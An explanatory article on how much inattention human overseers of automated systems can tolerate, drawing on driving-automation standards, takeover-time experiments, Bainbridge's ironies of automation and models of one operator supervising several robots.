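# How much inattention a human overseer of an AI system can be permitted

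## What a human overseer does and what counts as inattention

Many automated systems have a human overseer, whose job is to notice when the machine goes wrong and step in. Chemical plants and airliners have worked this way for decades. Self-steering cars now do too, as do software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as writing code or sending messages on someone's behalf. Nobody can stay attentive without a break, so anyone who designs or regulates such a system has to decide how much inattention it can tolerate. Cars offer the most evidence, partly because regulators have had to specify, in seconds, how long a driver's attention may lapse.

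In December 2025, an X user asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether drivers could text while using the company's Full Self-Driving software. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). Texting at the wheel was illegal in nearly every US state, and Tesla's Model Y manual told owners not to use handheld devices with Autopilot, the company's simpler driver-assistance package. Almost a year later, Tesla's fine print still required drivers to watch the road, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

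*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body whose vehicle rules the EU applies, requires a car of this type to prompt the driver to look back after five seconds of looking away. This does not permit drivers to look away for five seconds, since manufacturers must also design against any activity that ordinary driving would not permit. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that existing safety assessments no longer apply once drivers text, because they assumed the driver was taking part in the driving.

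### Three jobs under one name

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "oversight" for jobs that have little in common.

An overseer who watches continuously has to find errors without a prompt. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the standard vocabulary, uses "supervise" for this job. In its example, a driver notices that the cruise control is letting the gap to the car ahead close in a bend, and brakes. The driver has to know what correct behaviour looks like and be ready to act at once, but does not have to stare at the road without a break. SAE International points out that people in ordinary cars sample the road well enough while tuning a radio or adjusting the heating. So a glance at a phone does not by itself end the watching, though its length and timing matter a good deal. Anything the driver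 does besides driving while the car is under automation, including reading and phone use, is a non-driving task.

Standing by is a much lighter duty. The overseer waits for a transition demand, the system's request that the human take back control, which experimenters often call a takeover request. SAE International calls this receptivity rather than monitoring. Receptivity is the ability to turn one's attention reliably to a stimulus when it arrives, as people can when they hear a fire alarm or a telephone they weren't watching. The person standing by must be awake, in position, competent to drive and able to stop any other activity. They don't have to watch for the limits of the system's ability, because the system must detect those limits and signal them early.

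At an approval gate, a software agent stops and waits for a person to allow or refuse an action. Some cars work similarly. UNECE rules let a car propose a lane change that goes ahead only if the driver confirms it. SAE International describes a driverless car that stops in front of an object until a remote worker looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to drive on. The approver needs to pay attention only when a request arrives, and a lapse usually causes only delay. The danger is approving without looking, because a careless yes has the same effect on the machine as a considered one. The UNECE rules guard against this by forbidding the car to start the lane change if something is blocking the target lane, even after the driver confirms.

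One person can hold two of these jobs at once. For example, the driver who confirms a lane change under UNECE's rule must also watch the road before, during and after the manoeuvre.

### Where the driving levels break

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the attention required of the driver changes most between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver, now called the fallback user, may then look away but must take over when asked. From Level 4 upwards, the car can also get to safety without human help, and the person in the driving seat is a passenger.

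At both Level 2 and Level 3 of driving automation, the car steers and brakes. At Level 3, it also takes over from the human the job of noticing what happens on the road. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, summarizes the rule for Level 2 and below: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

A level describes the role that a manufacturer's design gives to the human, not how well the car drives. SAE International notes that a driver who neglects the road still has the driver's role. Tesla's Full Self-Driving remains a Level 2 system even though some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). A Level 3 car, by definition, keeps driving for at least several seconds after it signals for help. A long run of faultless trips in a Level 2 car does not guarantee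 the driver that time, though it may make looking away feel harmless.

If nobody answers the request, the car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, usually by stopping. SAE International requires cars to do this dependably only from Level 4 upwards. A Level 3 car might manage it where there is a clear hard shoulder but fail where there is none, so its fallback user is allowed to read but not to sleep.

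### Hands, eyes, mind and sleep

A driver can be partly absent by taking their hands off the wheel, which some Level 2 cars allow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) stresses in *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) that the duty to watch and intervene is the same with or without hands on the wheel. ISO largely avoids the phrase "hands-free" in case drivers conclude that their hands are free for something else. Letting go can still make drivers worse at intervening. In one experiment that ISO cites, drivers whose hands were off the wheel when the steering developed a fault steered too much or the wrong way and crossed more lane lines. Drivers who could keep one hand on the wheel recovered significantly better.

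Eyes off means the driver is not looking at anything relevant to driving. UNECE counts even a look at the instrument panel as looking away. Mind off means the driver is facing the road but thinking about something else, which psychologists call mind wandering. A sleeping driver has hands, eyes and mind off at once, and drowsiness slows reactions before the driver falls asleep.

These states do not follow a strict order. One driver may hold the wheel and look straight ahead while planning dinner, and another may let go of the wheel but follow the traffic closely. How much each state matters depends on the overseer's job. A watcher can let go of the wheel where the car allows it, and can look away briefly. A fallback user can let go of the wheel, look away and think about something else, provided that a request will bring their attention and hands back to driving. Someone who only approves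 actions can sleep between requests if the work can wait.

Rules and products, however, have to rely on what sensors can detect. A driver monitoring system infers whether the driver is engaged from steering sensors, which detect torque or the touch of a hand, or from a cabin camera, which tracks the eyes and head. When a driver falls asleep, the eyelids close, the head drops and the steering inputs stop. But a driver whose mind is wandering can still have both hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and UNECE concedes that present systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". ISO cites simulator studies that found an indirect sign, in which distracted drivers glanced less often at the mirrors and dashboard. However, a driver may also stare ahead because the road is difficult, so fewer glances are weak evidence of distraction at any particular moment.

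Even the states that are easier to detect sometimes go undetected. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla owners have defeated the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. The 43 videos in the headline, which NBC News collected, show owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. Because they are a collection of online clips, they establish that this happens but not how often.

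It is unclear how dangerous mind wandering is when driving is partially automated. ISO found no direct evidence that it reduces safety under partial automation. In manual driving, it is associated with slower responses to sudden events and shorter following distances. In one study, hospitalised drivers said it contributed to 17% of the crashes that were their fault and 9% of those that were not, though they were reporting from memory.

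In a test-track study that ISO describes, 21 of 76 participants crashed into an obstacle with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said they had not responded because they trusted the car to avoid it. Their minds may not have wandered, since a driver can see an obstacle and still expect the car to brake. A monitoring system that checked only hands and eyes would have classed all 21 as attentive. ISO therefore divides a driver's readiness into availability, engagement in the driving task and intention to intervene.

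### Warned and silent failures

How much attention an overseer must pay also depends on whether the machine can detect its own failures. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 car that loses a radar sensor. The car issues a transition demand, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the fallback user takes the wheel. Whether the user acts in time depends on two intervals. Takeover time runs from the transition demand, or from the first sign of a critical event, to the user's first deliberate control action. The time budget runs from the demand, or from the first visible sign of trouble, to the moment when harm becomes unavoidable. A fallback user can read while the car drives if their takeover time is comfortably shorter than the time budget.

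A warning is worth little without that margin. SAE International also describes a camera failure in a simpler, Level 1 car. The steering assistance switches off at the same moment the warning message appears, so the driver must steer immediately.

A silent failure is an error that the system does not detect and therefore does not warn the driver about. For example, the car might fail to recognise a stationary obstacle and continue as if the lane were clear. UNECE accepts that Level 2 systems may be unable to recognise some conditions. It requires manufacturers to document any limit that the system cannot detect and to justify why the car is still safe to operate. The driver has to notice these failures without a warning, so each second spent on a message leaves less time to respond.

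Some failures give no electronic warning but are hard to miss. SAE International holds the fallback user responsible for responding when a burst tyre pulls the car to one side, even without a request, but does not expect them to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror. Permission to look away at Level 3 therefore rests on the engineering claim that the car will catch its own serious errors early enough to hand over or deal with them. If the car misreads the road and does not detect the mistake, the design has nobody in place to catch it.

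### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case against relying on an overseer to watch all the time and so catch the silent failures as well. The paper is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers think people unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

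People are bad at monitoring for rare events. Drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

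A second difficulty, which also affects approval gates, is that a person can't check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer is there because it decides faster and on more information than a person can. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. An approver is prompted to act and so doesn't have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, but may still be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which AI agents act and a human operator monitors them.

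Taking over from an automatic system is no easier. Manual skills fade without use, and so does the operator's sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually run plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant's state. An overseer who must act suddenly has minimal information, when something has probably gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. Automation can also "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", which would turn silent failures into ones the overseer is warned about.

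Better machines do not remove the problem. UNECE makes the same point about cars four decades later, saying that drivers will tend to trust a better system more and supervise it less closely. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review based on case studies from three domains, found that the ironies persisted even as technology became faster and more reliable.

The original paper's argument relied on other people's studies, and a driver on a motorway has more to look at than someone watching a panel of steady dials. That difference may do less to keep drivers attentive than one would hope, since ISO cites a finding that detection of a rare visual target under partial automation declined in as little as 15 minutes.

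According to Bainbridge, manual shutdown can work if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs to build. Bainbridge thought engineers should not build the process if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

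## Calculating how long an overseer can look away

Bainbridge distinguished failures that give an operator several minutes to respond from failures that give only a few seconds. Putting numbers on these response times gives a rough idea of how long an overseer can look away. The calculation depends on whether a failure triggers a warning, because without one the overseer also has to notice the failure.

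### Warned failures

After a warning, the overseer has to take over and then put things right before harm occurs. A system that lets its overseer look away should therefore satisfy this condition:

takeover time + correction time ≤ time budget

Correction time is easy to forget because takeover time ends when the driver begins to act. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) put that moment at a steering input of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. The car is still heading for the obstacle then, and the driver may need several more seconds to brake, or to check a mirror and change lanes.

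The time available depends on the car's speed and how far ahead it detects trouble. A car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres a second, so if its sensors detect a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, it will reach the blockage in six seconds unless it slows down.

Takeover times vary, and a designer who planned around the mean would leave many drivers short of time. Liang and colleagues point out that the distribution usually has a long tail on the slow side, since nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but a few people take far longer than average. A lognormal distribution has this shape. If takeover times followed one with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, the 99th percentile would be about 8.1 seconds and the 99.9th about 11.6 seconds. These inputs are invented, though the mean is close to the 2.72 seconds that the review gives as an average across published studies.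 With them, about 1 person in 370 would take longer than 10 seconds. Assuming a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would lower that estimate to 1 in 650,000.

Correction time increases the share of drivers who respond too late. If the driver needs 3 seconds to steer clear, a 10-second budget leaves 7 seconds for the takeover, and about 1 driver in 47 takes longer than that. A fleet that issued 10,000 such takeover requests a day would get more than 200 late responses, even though the average driver would have 4 seconds to spare. Not all of these would end in a crash, because the car may be braking in the meantime.

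The lognormal curve also overstates how reliably drivers respond, because it implies that every driver responds eventually. A driver who has fainted may never respond, however long the time budget.

Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets that ten studies recommended. The average buffer was 6 seconds, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Because the takeover times were averages, the buffer has to cover slower responders as well as the time needed to make the correction.

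Asking earlier doesn't solve the problem, because sensors have limited range, drivers tend to take longer when given more time, and a request made well before any trouble is visible can seem like a false alarm. Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict how long its current driver will need and add a buffer. That buffer would have to cover prediction errors, especially for drivers who turn out to be slower than expected.

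### Silent failures

Without a warning, the overseer can prevent harm only if they are already watching or look back soon enough. Suppose the overseer repeatedly looks away for *a* seconds and then watches for *b* seconds. A failure first becomes visible at a random moment, and harm follows *T* seconds later. After looking back, the overseer needs *R* seconds to respond, including the time to make the correction.

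Provided that *T* is at least *R*, an overseer who is watching when the sign appears will respond in time. If the sign appears while they are looking away, it can go unseen for up to *T* − *R* seconds without harm. They will be too late if they still have more than that left to look away, which is the case during the first *a* − (*T* − *R*) seconds of each look. Dividing by the length of the whole cycle gives the share of failures that the overseer misses:

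share missed = max(0, *a* − (*T* − *R*)) / (*a* + *b*)

The "max" keeps the answer at zero when the looks away are short enough to be harmless.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an overseer alternates between looking away for 5 seconds and watching for 5 seconds. Harm occurs 6 seconds after the first sign of a failure, and the overseer takes 2.5 seconds to respond, so the sign can safely go unseen for 3.5 seconds. If the sign appears in the first 1.5 seconds of looking away, the overseer will see it too late. Those 1.5 seconds are 15% of the 10-second cycle, so the overseer responds too late to 15% of failures.

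This holds only if a person who is watching always notices a failure, and people watching for rare events miss some. If the overseer notices 80% of the failures they could have caught, which are the remaining 85%, they catch 68% of all failures and miss 32%. An overseer who never looked away would still miss 20%, so in this example failing to notice causes more misses than looking away.

The length of each glance away matters more than the total time spent looking away. An overseer who alternated 2.5 seconds of looking away with 2.5 seconds of watching would also look away half the time, but would miss no failures if they noticed perfectly. With 10 seconds of each, they would miss 32.5%. Average glance lengths can therefore mislead, as average takeover times can. Suppose that in one minute a driver looks away nine times for 2 seconds and once for 12. The average is 3 seconds, which seems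 safe when the limit is 3.5, but the 12-second glance leaves 8.5 seconds, about 14% of the minute, in which a failure would go unanswered.

The formula assumes that failures are equally likely to start at any moment. If drivers look away only when the road is easy and the system fails mostly when the road is hard, the true share of missed failures is lower. The formula also treats *T* and *R* as fixed, but in reality both vary, and *R* may grow after a long look away because the driver has to work out what has changed. The result is a share of failures, so the danger also depends on how often the system fails. Missing 15% of failures is far more dangerous if the car fails once a day than if it fails once in ten years. If *T* is shorter than *R*, even a driver who never looks away will be too late.

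### How long drivers choose to go without sight

Using the formula requires some idea of how long a driver can go without looking. In the 1960s, the researcher John Senders tried to find out by driving on a highway with his view blocked most of the time. He wore a motorcycle helmet with a visor sandblasted to let through light but no detail, and a timer repeatedly lifted the visor for a fraction of a second, as he recalled in Improbable Research's *Interview with Distracted-Driving Pioneer Senders* (2011).

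Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues (1967), in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving*, reported four experiments with this method, known as visual occlusion, on an interstate highway and a racetrack. They either set the speed and let drivers choose when to look, or set the timing of the looks and let drivers choose the speed. The faster the car went, the less time drivers were willing to go without seeing the road. Half a second of sight between blind periods was enough for an experienced driver to keep control on those roads.

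Senders's explanation was that uncertainty builds up while the driver can't see, and that the driver looks again when it reaches the most they will tolerate. Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues (2016), in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited*, put this into a simple equation:

events per metre of road × speed × time without sight = tolerated uncertainty

An event here is anything the driver has to take into account, such as a bend or an approaching car. On a given road, doubling the speed should halve the time a driver will go without looking, so the distance covered in that time stays the same. The data for one of the 1967 drivers, listed as J.W.S. (Senders's own initials), fit this well. That driver covered about 30 metres without looking, whatever the speed, which takes 1.8 seconds at 60 km/h and 0.9 seconds at 120 km/h.

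Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues then tested 97 drivers in a simulator whose screens stayed blank until the driver pressed a paddle for a half-second view. Drivers went an average of 3.8 metres blind at intersections, 9.9 metres in suburbs and 15.5 metres on highways. The average time they drove blind varied much less, from 0.67 to 0.95 seconds, because they slowed down where there was more to deal with. The median time on the highway was 0.71 seconds, but it varied widely among drivers, from 0.36 seconds at the 15th percentile to 1.10 at the 85th.

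Drivers chose longer blind periods in real traffic, with the view open by default. In *On the Difference Between Necessary and Unnecessary Glances*, Kircher, Kujala and Ahlström (2020) asked 25 experienced drivers on a Swedish motorway to block their view as often as they could without endangering anyone. The drivers wore glasses that they could black out with a finger switch, and a safety driver sat beside them with a second set of controls. Two drivers declined to block their view at all. For the others, the predicted average blind period was 1.53 seconds, and around a third of the periods lasted longer than 2 seconds. The longest reached 3.5 to 4 seconds, nearly always in the slow lane with no traffic nearby. Drivers spent 38% of their time blind when other traffic was far away and 12% when it was close.

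These figures record what drivers felt comfortable with, so it would be a mistake to read them as safe times for looking away, as Kircher and colleagues warn. Some drivers were cautious, and on average the motorway participants thought they had used only about 80% of their opportunities. Others may have been overconfident, since the number of times a driver strayed out of lane in Kujala and colleagues' simulator ranged from 2 to 120.

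Experiments that block drivers' view and don't restore it come closer to measuring the physical limit on how long they can look away. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* (Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström, 2021) cites one in which drivers in a simulated motorway curve with other traffic avoided crashing for about 7 seconds on average, though some crashed sooner.

A driver reading a message has to think about it, and so probably loses track of the traffic faster than a driver wearing blacked-out glasses, who can keep thinking about the road.

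Automation makes occlusion times even harder to apply. According to the review by Kujala and colleagues, drivers need to look less often when the car keeps its own distance or helps with the steering. When the car holds the lane, a driver's uncertainty about the lane builds up slowly, so a long look away feels comfortable. But if the steering fails silently, the car leaves the road as quickly as it would without automation. The time a driver is willing to go without looking is therefore a poor guide to the *a* that a silent failure would allow.

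### Judging attention by what the situation demands

Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström used the idea of spare attention to redefine inattention. In *Minimum Required Attention*, they objected that existing definitions were either unreasonably strict or relied on hindsight. A strict definition might count every glance away from the road ahead as distraction, although drivers have to check their mirrors and side roads. The motorway drivers in Kircher and colleagues' study looked away from the road ahead about 25% of the time even in ordinary driving. Under a definition based on hindsight, a glance counts as inattentive only because a crash followed.

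Another way to judge attention is to work out in advance what information a driver needs in a given situation, and to call the driver attentive if they get enough of it in time. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* describes how this works at a junction. The driver must check the area where traffic from the right could appear, whether or not a car is there, and must do so within a particular stretch of the approach. For a driver joining a main road, that stretch runs from where the view opens up to just before the car enters the junction. A driver who stares straight ahead throughout counts as inattentive even if nothing was coming, while one who glances at a shop sign after making every necessary check still counts as attentive.

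Most guidelines set a fixed limit on how long drivers can look away. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recommends that drivers be able to complete any task on an in-car device with single glances of no more than 2 seconds and no more than 12 seconds of looking away in total. Kircher and colleagues argue that a fixed limit is too strict on an empty motorway, where drivers would see many warnings as false alarms and learn to distrust them. Kujala and colleagues note that even a 1-second glance may be inattentive in some places, so a fixed limit can also be too lax.

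Fixed limits have practical advantages, though. A camera can time a glance without any information about the road, and good evidence links longer glances to more dangerous incidents in real traffic. The minimum required attention is much harder to compute. Traffic rules and road layouts determine which way a driver must look at a junction, but there is no equally clear rule for how often to check on a nearby lorry. *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* describes one attempt to combine the approaches. The algorithm's predecessor kept a single time buffer that drained while the driver looked away and refilled when they looked back, and it classed the driver as distracted if the buffer ran empty. The newer version has several buffers, and its requirements for the driver depend on the situation.

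Overseeing automation also calls for a fixed limit, because the theory bases its demands on things a driver can foresee, such as junctions, bends and other vehicles, while automation can fail silently on a straight, empty road that seems to demand almost no attention. A cap on every glance limits *a* even there, and situation-based requirements can shorten it further where the road is difficult. The situation justifies longer looks away only if the automation is also known to be reliable in that situation.

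### One overseer for several machines

Some overseers look away from one machine in order to attend to another. Researchers in human-robot interaction have a formula for how many machines a person can supervise in this way, a number they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. (Olsen and Goodrich speak of interaction effort, because much of the work is mental and hard to time.)

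number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can be left alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 15 seconds of help. While it works alone, the operator has time to help four others, so one person can run five robots. Better autonomy raises this number by lengthening the neglect time, and a better interface raises it by shortening the time each robot needs help. Slowing the robots down also raises it, because slower robots can go longer before they need help, but they get less done.

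No one should plan to reach the upper limit of five robots, because it would keep the operator busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) report in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that performance drops significantly when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. Three of these robots would keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four would do so 80% of the time, so three is a more sensible number.

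The formula also works only if the robots need help one at a time. If two need help at once, one has to wait 15 seconds. If all five lose their satellite signal together, the last waits a minute. Robots that share software or a network may well fail together, which is when they most need the operator.

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time to the interaction time:

number of machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

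If each robot spends 5 seconds in a queue and another 10 seconds in trouble before the operator realises, the five robots become three.

In their own experiment, unnoticed problems caused much longer waits than queues did. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission that ran several times faster than real time. Dealing with a drone's problem took 81.5 seconds on average, and a drone in a queue waited 35 seconds. When the operator had not noticed that a drone needed help, the wait averaged 263.7 seconds. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. Those percentages are rough because only three people used each version of the software.

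The 36% came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The worst results came from a version that showed upcoming busy periods and suggested how to reschedule them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

Even an operator who notices a problem promptly needs time to understand it. Olsen and Goodrich call this context acquisition and think it is probably the main limit on how many robots one person can run, however capable the robots become. It gets harder as the number of robots grows, because the operator has more to remember and has been away from each robot for longer. Interaction time therefore rises with the number of robots, and a calculation that uses the time measured with one robot will overestimate how many a person can run.

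Neglect time describes a gradual or tolerable loss of performance. A delivery robot that stops when it is stuck can wait its turn with little loss. If a machine keeps moving towards harm, the overseer must get to it, understand the problem and correct it within the time budget, even if it is last in the queue.

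## Experiments on how quickly people take back control

The examples above used mostly invented takeover times. Researchers have measured real ones in well over a hundred experiments, nearly always in driving simulators. The results are good evidence of what slows people down, but much weaker evidence of how much time is enough, because that depends on the slowest drivers and most experimenters report averages.

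### Inside a takeover experiment

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a fairly typical experiment at Delft University of Technology. Fifty-seven people took turns in a three-screen simulator after ten minutes of practice. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the participant played a memory game called an n-back task, which psychologists use to keep people mentally busy. A blue box kept moving, and the participant had to press a button when it returned to where it had been one step earlier, or two steps earlier in the hardest version.

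After 30 to 60 seconds, the car was seven seconds away from an accident blocking its lane. Three beeps sounded and the words "Please Take Over!" appeared on the windscreen. The participant had to stop playing the game, take the controls, pass the accident on the left and return to the right-hand lane, then hand the driving back to the car. Each participant did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities and three difficulty levels.

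The simulator recorded how long each person took to make a first deliberate input. The researchers judged driving quality by the hardest braking, the sharpest steering and the shortest time to collision, which is how soon the car would have hit the obstacle at its current speed. Participants also rated their performance and their fear of an accident, and said how much more or less time they would have liked. Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic people braked harder, steered more sharply and felt less safe.

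Other experiments follow the same sequence but vary the details. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator papers in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. In 20 of them something blocked the lane, and in others the lane markings faded, the car ahead braked or a pedestrian stepped out. Participants played a game, such as Tetris or Candy Crush, in 16 of the papers. Time budgets ranged from 1.7 to 60 seconds. Teams also defined the moment of takeover differently, with one counting braking at 2% of maximum pressure and others requiring 10%.

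Researchers measure the quality of a takeover less often than its speed. Only 8 of those 36 papers reported how many people crashed. In *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) excluded 21 of the 107 papers they assessed for a review because those papers had no objective measure of quality.

### What speeds people up and slows them down

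*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, pooling 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Its 520 mean times, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Individual drivers' times varied more widely than these means. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds.

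Takeover experiments differ in many ways at once, so comparing their averages can mislead. Zhang and colleagues analysed the data by three methods. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in hand. This isolates a cause, but each comparison used only 4 to 17 studies. Second, they correlated 18 features of the experiments with the mean takeover times across all 520 conditions, which uses far more data but doesn't separate the causes. Third, they fitted a regression that used all the data and allowed each study its own baseline. A finding supported by all three methods is fairly reliable.

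The regression gives an estimate for a common set-up and for each version that changes one feature of it. In the common set-up, a Level 3 car sounds a request for the driver to take over at most 8 seconds before a collision. The driver has no other traffic to consider and is doing a visual task that leaves their hands free.

| Change to the common set-up | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
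| No change | 2.15 s |
| Partial automation instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s |
| The request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| The request is not audible | 2.66 s |
| A device in the driver's hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency (for example, 8 to 15 seconds to a collision) | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency (15 seconds or more, or no foreseeable collision) | 3.43 s |

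In these experiments, urgency affects how quickly drivers take back control more than anything they are doing. Direct comparisons within experiments show effects in the same direction for the main factors, and some of the effects are larger. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to regain control, while a visual task that left their hands free added 0.29 seconds.

People also got faster with practice, taking over a full second sooner the second time than the first. They were about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request from a schedule or from the weather and traffic.

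The form of the alert matters mainly when drivers can miss it. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to requests they could hear or feel than to purely visual ones, though this estimate rests on five studies or fewer. The average understates how slow some responses can be. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, cite an experiment in which late detection of a purely visual request raised the 95th percentile of reaction times from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds.

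Conditions that slow the average driver slow the slowest drivers even more. Zhang and colleagues had both the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times for 397 conditions, and the two had a correlation of 0.82. Suppose the standard deviation is always half the mean, which is realistic for many of these experiments, and takeover times follow the lognormal curve used earlier. The 99th percentile is then 8.1 seconds for a mean of 3 seconds, as before, and 5.4 seconds for a mean of 2 seconds. Adding one second to the mean therefore adds 2.7 seconds to the 99th percentile. By the same reasoning, the 0.56 seconds that a handheld device adds in the table would require about 1.5 seconds more in the time budget.

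Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a generally safe time budget from their data, because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

### Why more time makes takeovers slower and better

Drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time to do it. In the direct comparisons, the longer time budget added an average of 1.35 seconds to the takeover. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, included in Liang and colleagues' review, the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget. With 15 seconds, the mean fell slightly to 3.08 seconds.

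Takeover times vary much more widely without time pressure. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to take over in ordinary motorway conditions with no hazard ahead. The 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to Claims Journal (2017).

Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. A driver with three seconds left grabs the wheel or stamps on the brake, while the same driver with ten seconds can check the mirrors, adjust the seat and decide whether to brake or change lanes. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how urgent the driver thinks the situation is, and a short takeover time may be a sign of danger. Several experiments found that people with little time responded fast but braked or steered hazardously.

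A later meta-regression of 51 studies similarly found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more weaving in the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. But takeover time rose by only 1.8% for each additional second of time budget, so ten more seconds would lengthen a 2.7-second takeover by about half a second. Contrary to Zhang and colleagues, the meta-regression also found that urgent requests were associated with slower takeovers and heavier traffic with faster ones. Teams classify urgency and traffic differently and draw on different mixes of studies, which may explain the conflict. These averages are not a sound basis for predicting how long a particular driver will take on a particular road.

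Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments from 48 articles and found only weak evidence that having less time to take over impairs drivers' performance. Displays that gave drivers extra information during the takeover made no difference. Weaver and DeLucia nevertheless concluded that developers should focus on giving drivers more time. That seems right when drivers have only a few seconds, which is plainly dangerous. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and Wu in which the probability of a crash levelled off near zero once drivers had more than 10 seconds.

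Beyond some point, giving drivers more warning may do harm. A driver may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm, or may go back to the phone. In research on two-stage warnings that Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite, people preferred a seven-second interval, and a nine-second interval led them to pay more attention to their other task. An early request also cuts the automated drive short for no benefit.

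In their review, Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then decline. They draw this as an upside-down U without numbers on its axes, and their "outcomes" include comfort and efficiency as well as safety. They expect safety to stay high after the peak. The preferred length also depends on the driver. In one reviewed experiment, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The case against very short budgets is therefore much stronger than the case against long ones.

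### Fixed and adaptive time budgets

Seven seconds is the most common time budget in the literature, largely because a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues used it. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different situations. Tanshi and Söffker, for example, judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

The alternative is an adaptive budget, in which the car adds a buffer to the takeover time it predicts. Liang, Calvert and van Lint used their Delft experiment to work out how large the buffer should be. Drivers did best when they had five or six seconds left after taking control, and most wanted more than seven seconds in total. Their preferences fitted a simple equation:

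preferred time budget = 0.86 × median takeover time + 6.14 seconds

The researchers used the same answers to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. A driver with a predicted time of 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds. The rule's average error against the drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a flat seven seconds.

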